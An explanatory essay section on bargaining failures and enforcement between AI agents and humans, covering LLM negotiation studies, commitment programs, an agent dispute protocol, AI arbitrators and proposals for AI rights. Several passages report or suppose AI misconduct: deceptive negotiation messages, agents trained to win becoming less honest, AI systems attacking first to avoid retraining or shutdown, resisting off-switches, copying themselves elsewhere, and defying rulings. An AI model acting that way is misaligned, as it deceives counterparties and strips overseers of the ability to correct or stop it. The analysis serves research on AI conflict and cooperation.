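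This works only if the inspector can tell real arms from fake ones. If the inspector misses half the fakes, the bond has to be more than 120, more than the whole prize. Inspections could also remove strong sides' reason to hide weapons, or make them refuse the court for fear that the inspector will reveal what it finds. Meirowitz and colleagues leave the effects of inspections on arming and war to future research.

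Making all arms visible wouldn't necessarily bring peace either. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) studies countries that choose their weapons and then decide whether to fight. When the losses from war are moderate, some countries arm to attack, others arm to deter attack and others stay weak, so there is always some chance of war.

### Is it fair to pay the strong?

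Suppose B dug a well on its own land, and A, which is stronger, wants it. The well is worth 100. A would win a fight with probability 0.7, and fighting would reduce A's payoff by 10 and B's by 15. A forecast-anchored ruling gives A 70, although A has no right to any of the well.

People who accept such rulings can reply that the court didn't make A strong. B keeps 30 under the ruling and would average 15 from a fight. If the court gave B everything and nobody enforced the decision, A would attack and B would again average 15. On this view, B is better off accepting the award to A because it prevents a fight.

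That is right only if A's threat is real. If the well were worth only 10, A would gain 7 on average by fighting but lose 10 in the process, so B could ignore the threat. A court that still gave A 70% would be rewarding a threat A had no reason to carry out, and A could make the same claim to every small thing B owns. The court therefore has to predict whether A would fight at all, as well as who would win. It must also prevent more harm from fighting than it causes by encouraging extra arming and extra claims.

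The opposing view is that a court should protect B's right to the well and that enforcement is worth the cost. Enforcement may even reduce total spending, because A and B have no reason to arm over the well if strength no longer affects the outcome. In the contest model, they would otherwise spend 50 on arming, so they could spend nearly 50 on enforcement and still be better off.

But the enforcer has to be able to take more than 60 from A, since that is what A could get by fighting. It also must not use that power to take the well for itself. The rights have to be fairly clear in advance, because if the ruling depends on who hires better lawyers, the two sides may spend as much on lawyers as they would have spent on weapons. A won't agree to such a court once it knows it is strong and in the wrong, so the parties have to agree before then, or someone has to impose the court on them.

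Hörner and colleagues conclude that a mediator's skill can make enforcement unnecessary, and they quote a warning that settlements based on a mediator's leverage may not last. Their proof doesn't refute the argument for ruling on rights, though, because it assumes an arbitrator who can enforce an award but can't make anyone take part. That arbitrator has to offer strong sides as much as they expect from war. A court that could summon both sides and enforce its rulings could order A to leave B's well alone without giving A anything in return for staying peaceful.

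## How AI systems bargain and what they can prove to each other

A and B could be AI agents bargaining for companies or governments, or for themselves. Like people, they can fail to settle because they expect different results or because one knows something the other doesn't. But AI agents may be able to read each other's code and bind themselves in ways that people can't. Researchers have begun to test how language models bargain, but most work on code-reading and commitment is still theoretical.

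### Haggling over rice

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had language models trade ten cheap goods. For a kilogram of rice, the seller had a minimum price between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer had a maximum between $2.10 and $3.00. In each of up to six rounds, both sent a message and named a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. If they never agreed, both got nothing.

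Five models each bargained against themselves 320 times, 80 times in each of four conditions: both sides knew both price limits, only the seller knew both, only the buyer knew both, or each side knew only its own. Every model made a deal at least 97.5% of the time in every condition.

The side that knew less got more of the gain from trade. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 70% of it as the buyer when only the seller knew both sides' limits, and 68% as the seller when only the buyer knew them. The other four models showed the same pattern. The paper's tables support this result, though one passage implies that the uninformed side did worse.

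Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed side named an ambitious price and the informed side conceded. They contrast this with theories in which the informed side gets most of the gain. Those predictions depend on who makes offers and in what order, so the result may reflect the procedure as much as the models.

GPT-5.2 rated the messages for honesty, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for helping the other side even to the sender's own disadvantage. Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. One seller whose minimum price was $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". Some of the messages GPT-5.2 rated were its own, so the scores are only a rough guide.

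The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its own profit. Training it as a buyer moved the average price in its favor by about 45% of the gain from trade and lowered its honesty score by 0.35. One version trained as a seller raised the average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money. When one model learned both roles by bargaining with itself, it made fewer deals and wasted up to 14% more of the possible gain. If companies train agents mainly to win, the high deal rates of untrained models may not last.

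### Three rounds instead of one

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, gave nine models a harder problem. A buyer and a seller negotiate how many units the buyer will purchase and what the buyer will pay. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 40 or 80 units. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds. Each extra round reduces a side's profit by 10% to 60%, and both sides know the rates.

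The experiment had 16 conditions, which differed in the buyer's demand, who made the first offer and how costly delay was. Each model bargained with itself 15 times in each condition, for 2,160 negotiations in all. The last row of the table shows how perfectly rational bargainers would do.

| Models | Reached a deal | Average rounds | Share of possible profit | Share after counting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
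| Flagship | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Older | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| Theory | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |

Older models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for flagships. But the flagships took the longest to agree. Depending on the condition, delay alone cost between 21% and 34% of the possible profit. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test, since a round between two language models takes only seconds in practice.

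The models' split of the profit depended mostly on how much each side lost from delay. A company can exploit this by telling its agent to act more patient than the company is. When both sides lost only 10% a round, they took 3.39 rounds on average to agree, the longest of any delay setting, but they made a deal 98% of the time.

### What if the talks fail?

In both experiments, unlike in a lawsuit, the two sides get nothing if the talks fail, and neither can force the other into a costly contest. A price of $2.10 for rice also suits every possible buyer and seller, so they could always trade without learning anything about each other. In the screening model with a wide range of p, no single payment suited everyone.

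The private information is different too. The shopkeeper would learn from the electrician's log what a trial is worth to both of them, but a seller who learned a rice buyer's limit would know only what the rice is worth to the buyer. So when the electrician refuses to pay, the shopkeeper has to reconsider her own chances at trial. A rice seller whose offer fails still knows that having no deal is worth zero.

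These deal rates are a poor guide to how often AI agents would settle a dispute if one of them expected to win a fight. A closer test would give each agent a strength the other can't see and let either start a contest that uses up resources if talks fail.

### Revealing only if the other side does

An AI agent could let the other side inspect its code or its weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) instead of handing over documents as in discovery. Both sides could also give private data to a trusted third party that reveals only the result they need. Secure multi-party computation uses cryptography to produce that result without anyone seeing all the data.

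*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that reveal information only if the other side accepts certain terms. Its first example is a war that ordinary disclosure can't prevent. An attacker doesn't know whether a defender is weak or strong. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point that the attacker could raid.

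Suppose a territory is worth 100 and a war would cost each side 10. A weak defender would win 30% of the time and a strong one 70%. If 90% of defenders are weak, the attacker's best single offer lets the defender keep 20. A weak defender accepts, but a strong one fights because war is worth 60 to it. If the strong defender admitted inspectors, the attacker would offer it 60, no more than war is worth to it, and could then raid the weak point the inspectors had revealed. Strong defenders therefore refuse inspection too, so the attacker learns nothing from a refusal and the unravelling argument fails.

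In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each side hands its decisions to a program that can see the other side's program. If the other side's program is the agreed one, the first program reveals its own side's private information and carries out the agreed terms. Otherwise, it punishes the other side and reveals nothing to them.

Suppose the terms forbid the raid and give a weak defender 30 and a strong one 70. Each kind of defender gets 10 more than it would from war. The attacker averages 66, compared with 56 if it always had to fight. It would average 74 if it offered 20 and a weak defender accepted, but the defender's program is bound to refuse that offer, even though a weak defender would also get 20 from fighting.

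The general result is a folk theorem. Any outcome the sides could jointly produce can be an equilibrium if each side, given its private information, expects at least as much as it could get while the others punished it. This includes every efficient outcome. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit doesn't apply because the programs can check private information instead of relying on each side's claims.

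The theorem's assumptions are strong. Each side must be able to prove its private information and commit to a program that the other can read. They also need the same initial beliefs about what secrets are likely, and a shared source of random numbers. Even then, the theorem doesn't determine which terms they should choose. Terms that gave each defender 5 less would also work, but a program written for one set of terms would punish a program written for the other.

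Requiring identical programs is also fragile, because a harmless difference in the code could start a war. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore adapt a program by Caspar Oesterheld that simulates the other side and cooperates if the other side would. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without checking, which stops the two programs from simulating each other forever. A cheat can exploit this, but if ε is 1%, cheating gains at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. With only two sides, the new program is very similar to Oesterheld's, according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024).

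### Inspecting without keeping a copy

An agent that shows its code may reveal its secrets before the other side has agreed to anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for its strategy separate from its private information. Alternatively, each agent could put a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies read each other's code in full but report only what each agent's program agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes everything inside it.

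This doesn't require a judge or mediator, but both sides have to trust the box. It would have to catch secrets hidden in innocent-looking messages, and each side would need proof that the agent outside runs the same code as the copy inside.

The box also can't hide what the agreement reveals. An attacker that has to let the defender keep 70 knows the defender is strong, even if it never learns where the weak point is. If A has a secret way into B's computers, generous terms for A may prompt B to look for it, which is the same weakness A's surprise attack has.

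Reading a neural network's weights also may not be enough to predict what it will do. An ordinary program may contain a line that rejects any offer below 50, but a network's commitments may be spread across a huge number of weights. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated. They wrote in 2023 that no AI system was transparent enough for their scheme. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, from June 2026, still lists tools for verifying commitments among the things AI systems might develop.

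### Humans and AI systems

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to humans and AI systems with conflicting goals and roughly human-level power. Goldstein argues that information failures and commitment problems are both especially likely between them.

Humans and AI systems would each find it hard to estimate their chance of winning a war against the other. Test scores don't translate into odds of victory, no such war has ever happened, and humans can't read an AI system's plans from its weights. Two sides that are equally unsure could still agree on a deal, so Goldstein adds reasons to expect them to disagree about the odds. Humans and AI systems may analyze evidence differently, and people who see AI as a docile tool may think they are certain to win.

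The main commitment problem is that AI systems are likely to become more powerful. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the resources in dispute, and the AI side's chance of winning will rise from 0.2 to 0.6. Its expected share of the resources from war is 0.16 today and will be 0.48 later. That increase of 0.32 is more than the 0.2 that peace would save, so a deal fails under Powell's condition. If the chance rose only to 0.4, the increase would be 0.16 and a deal could hold. The argument is therefore strongest if AI abilities improve in sudden jumps.

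Some deals would themselves shift power. An AI system that agrees to have an off-switch becomes weaker and has less to bargain with later.

Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies can stop at a coastline or spare each other's cities, but AI systems may have no territory or civilians. In Goldstein's example, restraint is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely to show restraint too. Without an obvious place to stop, each side may be less confident than that.

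These arguments rely on analogies with human wars, and many of them apply less well to disputes between AI agents. Two agents built on the same model may analyze evidence in much the same way, and could have thousands of earlier disputes to learn from. But an upgrade to one of them could suddenly shift the balance of power.

### Demands that can't both be met

The shopkeeper can say that she'll never accept less than 65, but she can still change her mind just before trial. An AI agent might be able to prove that it can't lower its demand. Both sides could then bind themselves to incompatible demands, a cause of conflict that the litigation models mostly leave out.

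DiGiovanni models bargaining between AI systems in two stages. In the first, each agent can limit what it will later accept, learn about the other's commitments, or prepare in other ways. In the second, once each knows which program the other will use, the programs exchange demands. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource. If not, each follows its plan for a failed negotiation, which may be to fight.

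In the earlier example, a fight was worth 60% of the prize to A and 15% to B, so both preferred a settlement that gave A between 60% and 85% to a fight. Suppose that, before they talk, A can commit to accepting no less than 80%, and B can commit to giving A no more than 65%. If neither commits, they settle with A getting 72.5%. The table shows what each gets, as a percentage of the prize.

| | B stays flexible | B commits |
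|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | A 72.5, B 27.5 | A 65, B 35 |
| A commits | A 80, B 20 | A 60, B 15 (they fight) |

Each gains by committing if it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to stay flexible. If both put that chance at 50%, both commit and they fight, even though they agree about who would win and have no secrets about their strength.

Each was wrong about the other's commitment. An equilibrium would rule out such mistakes, but DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents reach one. They may commit at different times, and an agent may even refuse to learn what the other has done. If B knows that A won't see B's commitment, B can't use it to pressure A, but B can also refuse to look at A's.

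Agents can also make incompatible demands because their developers have different ideas of fairness. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché et al., 2021) gives the example of one agent that maximizes the total payoff and another that maximizes the smaller of the two payoffs. In the paper's experiments, learning algorithms that usually produce cooperation failed to do so when the agents could disagree about what was fair. Agents that could switch between standards of fairness cooperated much more, but this flexibility made them easier to exploit.

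### A second chance for clashing programs

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes programs that can renegotiate after their demands clash. Suppose two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting between their clients, A and B. The first time slot is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, the second is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own client's favorite, they schedule no meeting and both clients get nothing.

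A renegotiating program first works out what would happen if both sides kept their original demands. If those demands would clash and both programs accept the same improvement, they carry it out, which here means choosing the third slot. If the other program can't renegotiate or selects a different improvement, each keeps its original demand.

To make agreement more likely, a program can list several improvements it would accept and adjust the list to the other program. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each side does at least as well by its own estimate if it uses a program that will renegotiate up to a certain point. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. If both sides use such programs, each gets at least its payoff in the efficient outcome it likes least. In the scheduling example, this guarantees each client a payoff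 of at least 1.

For this to work, the agents have to commit independently, be able to verify each other's programs, and know what every outcome is worth to both sides. Each must also believe that its own willingness to renegotiate won't lead the other to demand more. And they have to choose to renegotiate even when it neither helps nor hurts.

The guarantee is little help to A and B. Giving the whole prize to either side is efficient, so the guaranteed payoff for each is zero, and both expect more than that from a fight. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* explains that the result still rules out mutual annihilation if both sides would rather give in to any demand than suffer it.

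A and B might still replace their fight with a lottery that A wins 70% of the time. This lottery is a forecast-anchored ruling that their programs carry out, and it is worth 70 to A and 30 to B. But if A insists on that lottery and B insists on a coin toss, they fight anyway.

An unreliable remedy could even cause more fights. In the table above, if each side correctly expects the other to commit 60% of the time, neither gains by changing its behavior, and 36% of disputes end in a fight. Suppose the programs agree on the 70–30 lottery after half of all clashes. A clash is then worth an average of 65 to A and 22.5 to B, so neither loses by committing. If both always commit, half of all disputes end in a fight. The proof doesn't cover this effect because it holds each side's beliefs about the other's program fixed.

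DiGiovanni's 2026 model also leaves out private information, on the view that including it wouldn't greatly change which remedies are most promising. The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise expects that conditional disclosure could extend the renegotiation result to agents with secrets. But the lottery works only if both sides accept its odds, so A would still reject the lottery if A expected to do better by launching a secret surprise attack.

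## Courts and arbitrators for AI agents, and who enforces their rulings

Two programs that carry out a lottery don't need a judge, but in most disputes somebody has to decide what the AI agents agreed to do and whether they did it, and then the loser has to accept the decision.

When an AI agent books a hotel room for a company, the parties to the contract are the company and the hotel, and a court can make either of them pay. But an AI system that no court can readily compel is in the same position as A and B, and will obey a ruling only if it prefers obeying to fighting.

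### A dispute over a hotel room

The *Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol* (ADRP; Stone, 2026) proposes a procedure for disputes over purchases that AI agents make. Stone, who works at the company SwarmSync.AI, filed it as a draft in April 2026 with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can file such a draft, and this one is Stone's own proposal, not an IETF standard. It expires on 27 October 2026 and reports no decided cases.

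In Stone's example, a small business tells its agent to book a $250 hotel room in Portland. The business means Portland, Oregon, but the agent books a room in Portland, Maine.

When the business set up the agent, it signed an arbitration agreement that names a pool of arbitrators, the governing law and the fees. Stone intends the agreement to be binding under the Federal Arbitration Act, so that American courts would enforce it against the business. A third party holds the $250 in escrow until the deal is final.

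Software logs what the agent does. Each signed entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it, so if anyone alters an old entry, the code in the next one no longer matches. The log proves that the agent booked a room in Maine, but not that the business wanted it to.

The agent can flag the problem, but only the business can file a dispute. It has 72 hours to file and must pay a fee of 10%, or $25. If it doesn't, the hotel gets the money. The time limits and fees depend on the tier.

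| Tier | Time to file | Fee | Who decides | Deadline for a ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | None, because the deal is final at once | None | Nobody | None |
| L2, up to $1,000 | 72 hours | 10%, between $1 and $100 | AI arbitrators | 4 hours |
| L3 | 14 days | 10%, between $50 and $1,000 | Human arbitrators | 24 hours |

A program settles disputes about the log itself, such as a broken chain or an expired authorization, while arbitrators settle disputes about what the order meant. Stone wants every order to include tests that software can run, and a test for the right state would have caught this mistake. The business didn't include any tests, so the arbitrators find the order ambiguous and award the business 70% of the money. The escrow holder pays $175 to the business and $75 to the hotel. The business also loses half its fee, which leaves it with $162.50.

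Either side can appeal within 12 hours for one and a half times the original fee, and the appeal ruling is final. The protocol stores every ruling under the order's template. Later arbitrators have to search for rulings on similar templates and either follow them or explain why the new case is different, but the first version doesn't include the search tool.

This store of precedents could help people settle. If a hundred earlier rulings on the same template split the money 70–30, the business should accept any refund above $162.50, and the hotel should be willing to pay at least $175. But none of the protocol's six message types is a settlement offer, so the two would have to bargain outside it.

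Some of the incentives also encourage buyers to file weak claims. If the arbitrators miss their deadline, the buyer gets a full refund, so a buyer with a weak case benefits when the arbitrators are overloaded. A buyer with more than about a 10% chance of a full refund gains on average by filing. To discourage excessive filing, Stone suggests letting each business dispute at most 0.5% of its transactions from the past 30 days. Read literally, this would stop a business with fewer than 200 transactions in that period from filing at all.

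Stone hopes that software will settle more than 90% of disputes without an arbitrator, but one contributor credited in the draft puts the chance of this below 40%. Stone also claims that about 40% of cases at Kleros, an online arbitration service, concern unclear instructions, but gives no specific source for the figure.

### Arbitrators who use AI

Arbitration bodies have begun to use AI in real cases. In late 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) launched an "AI Arbitrator" for construction disputes. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described it as the first AI tool that a major arbitration body had used to generate awards.

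A human arbitrator decides every case handled with AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator, so the tool's name is misleading. Both sides must agree to use it, and it handles only two-party disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents. The software summarizes each side's claims and evidence, and both sides correct the summaries. It then analyzes the main issues and drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and issues. The parties never see the draft. According to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), AAA-ICDR trained the tool on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards.

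AAA-ICDR's *AI Arbitrator* reports cost savings of 35–45% and rulings that come 20–25% sooner, but it does not give the number of cases behind these figures. Under the trial-rate formula, cutting a dispute's total cost by 40%, from 20 to 12, would raise the share of disputes that go to arbitration from 50% to 70%, unless rulings also became easier to predict.

The human arbitrator also protects the award from a challenge in court. In Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, the lawyer Omer Er warns that a losing party could argue that the arbitrator improperly handed the decision to a machine. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that apparently accepted such an argument and set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI. Arbitrators can reduce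 this risk by checking the software's work more carefully, but that uses up some of the savings.

### Can you trust a judge you can practice on?

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a mock war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. Versions of the appeal varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, and Posner and Saran couldn't make it behave like the judges by changing its instructions.

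A judge that follows precedent is easier to predict, which should help people settle. But the evidence comes from one mock case with a model that is now old. A model that ignores sympathy may also still respond to other parts of a party's presentation. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) already advises lawyers to write for "AI readability", with clear headings and exhibits in a logical order.

Parties may soon be able to test what works on an AI arbitrator. In March 2026 AAA-ICDR announced a Resolution Simulator, which predicts how an arbitrator might decide a case. Dechert reports that it uses the same AI reasoning as the AI Arbitrator and that one side can use it alone. If the other side doesn't see the result, the prediction is private information.

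The simulator could also make both sides too optimistic. Suppose a builder and a client are fighting over 100, arbitration would cost them 10 each, and the builder has an even chance of winning. They settle for 50. Now suppose each side tries twenty versions of its statement in the simulator and keeps the best, which raises its chance of winning by 15 percentage points if the other side hasn't done the same. If each thinks only it has done this, the builder puts its chance at 0.65 and the client puts it at 0.35. The gap of 0.3 is larger than C/J, which is 20/100, or 0.2, so they go to arbitration. There the two advantages cancel out, and the builder still has an even chance.

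AI agents would make this worse because they could easily try thousands of versions. One solution is to run the simulator only once, after both sides have submitted their final statements, and show them both the result. This would give them a shared forecast without letting them practice. The AI Arbitrator's summaries may also help because they reword both sides' arguments.

### Rights for AI systems that could fight

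The hotel and the builder have to obey a ruling because a state can take their money if they don't. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) considers AI systems that have their own goals and roughly as much power as humans. Goldstein also applied Fearon's model of war to AI.

Today an AI system is legally the property of a company. If the system's goals differ from the company's, the company has a reason to retrain or replace it, and the legal right to do so. Either would stop the system from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to attack first. The company gets most of the benefit from a shutdown, but everyone else shares the danger if the system fights back.

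Salib and Goldstein represent this with a simple game. The numbers are only illustrative, but their order matters.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000, although they would get 3,000 each if they left each other alone.

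Threatening to punish the AI system won't help if it already expects humans to delete it. A right not to be deleted might help, but humans lose whatever the AI system gains from it. The AI system needs more than 1,000 to give up attacking, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer using it for their own purposes over leaving it alone. With 5,000 to share, both can get enough. If a successful attack were worth only 3,999, no division would give both enough, even though the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. Humans would also gain by taking the right away later, so the AI system has little reason to trust that the right will last.

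A contract not to attack is no better, because the winner of a war could destroy the court that was supposed to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein suggest making many small deals instead. An AI system could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. To do this, it would need the rights to make contracts, to own what it earns and to sue people who damage it or its property, all of which corporations already have.

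In one example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, which is small enough for an ordinary court to enforce. A successful attack is worth 5,000 but ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, so trading was the better choice.

### Is the trade worth enough?

This calculation gives a trade many years from now the same value as one today. With enough discounting, no number of trades is worth more than attacking, although Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more trades are needed. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before it, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 today, and attacking is still better. At a discount rate of 5% a year, endless monthly trades are worth about 740 and endless daily trades about 22,400. So the argument works only if trades are frequent or large, as well as long-lasting.

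Trade also doesn't guarantee peace, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. If one side attacks, the other gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by continuing to trade. When future trade is worth 6,000, trading is better only if the other side is less than 50% likely to attack. When it is worth 10,000, the limit is 83%. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights while AI systems are still weak. Humans would give up some profit by doing so, which would help show that they intend to keep trading.

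Evidence from human societies suggests that trade can reduce conflict. Salib and Goldstein cite a study which found that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases was about to stop needing the other.

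### Would either side obey a costly judgment?

Suppose a court orders an AI system to pay for damage it has caused. If future trade is worth 6,000 to the system and an attack is worth 5,000, it will obey any judgment below 1,000. If it becomes stronger and an attack is worth 5,800, it will obey only judgments below 200. If human work also becomes less useful to it, so that future trade is worth only 4,000, it will attack even if the court orders it to pay nothing.

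Humans have the same temptation, since they run the courts and write the laws and could cancel an AI system's property rights when respecting them becomes expensive. Salib and Goldstein reply that this would also end the trade that makes the rights valuable. They point out that most governments don't tax foreign companies enough to make the companies' property rights worthless, even though those companies can't vote.

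They also argue that comparative advantage could keep human work useful for a long time. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and can do her own taxes in half an hour should still pay an accountant $300 to do them, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI system that is short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers even if it could do the job better itself. The argument fails if the system is short of something humans need to survive, such as energy, because it could then gain more by taking the energy than by hiring the humans.

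Salib and Goldstein propose several ways to stop power from shifting too far. The law could give AI systems rights on the condition that they don't improve themselves without human oversight, buy weapons or seek political influence. Penalties would depend on how much power the system stood to gain by breaking the rule, since it may not have harmed anyone yet. But a ban on self-improvement is also an order that sets a system back, and the system will obey it only while it has more to lose than to gain by disobeying. Humans would also have to notice violations early.

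Salib and Goldstein accept that rights won't help if an AI system becomes so strong that humans can't threaten it and have nothing to offer it. They argue that such a system would be just as dangerous without rights, and that for weaker systems rights will at worst delay a war that would have happened anyway. The second claim depends on treating the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, and they note that other games might describe it instead. They also admit that a delay could make things worse if an AI system used its earnings to become unbeatable.

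### What could enforce a ruling

A ruling holds if the loser would lose more by defying it than by obeying. Several things can create that loss.

| Source of enforcement | Largest dispute it can secure | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Assets in escrow | One where defiance gains less than the deposit | The harm is larger than the deposit, or someone robs the escrow holder |
| Control of computing resources | One where defiance gains less than the computing power is worth | The AI system copies itself elsewhere, or the enforcer depends on its work |
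| Exclusion from trade | One where defiance gains less than future trade is worth | Some partners keep trading, or the system no longer needs them |
| Reputation | One where defiance gains less than the system would lose in later deals | The system changes its name, or nobody can tell who was at fault |
| A stronger third party | One where defiance gains less than the third party can take away | The third party favors one side, keeps the prize, or becomes the weaker one |

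Escrow works well for the hotel room because neither side holds the disputed money. It works less well if the mistake also costs the business a $10,000 contract, since only $250 is in escrow. In a dispute over an entire prize, A would have to deposit more than 60% of the prize's value.

Control over computing can secure much more. Suppose humans have a switch that stops an attack half the time and leaves the AI system with nothing when it works. An attack is then worth 2,500 on average instead of 5,000, so it takes only 834 trades to outweigh it instead of 1,667. But humans could also use the switch to attack the AI system. The AI system would have less to fear if a neutral body controlled the switch and could use it only after a ruling.

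Excluding an AI system from trade requires little of the court, but each of the system's trading partners has to give up profitable deals. Each partner gains if it secretly keeps trading with the system while the others stop.

Reputation works best in small groups where people deal with each other repeatedly. Salib and Goldstein cite Robert Ellickson's *Order Without Law* (1991), which describes neighbors who settle disputes by informal rules instead of going to court. Salib and Goldstein expect trade with AI systems to be too large and impersonal for such rules. An AI system may also be able to start again under a new name more easily than a neighbor could. Stone's protocol records reputations, but its first version doesn't use them.

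A stronger third party can enforce rulings in the largest disputes. A state does this for the hotel and the builder, and it could do the same for two AI systems if it is stronger than both. But in a dispute between humans and AI systems, a human court belongs to one of the sides.

Weaker penalties can together be enough to enforce a ruling. Suppose an AI system would gain 60 by defying one, but would lose a deposit of 20, computing power worth 15 and future trade worth 30. It would lose 65 in total, so it obeys. But these penalties can also shrink together. If the system becomes strong enough to gain 80 by defying the ruling, it may also have its own data centers and need only half as much trade, in which case it would lose only 35.
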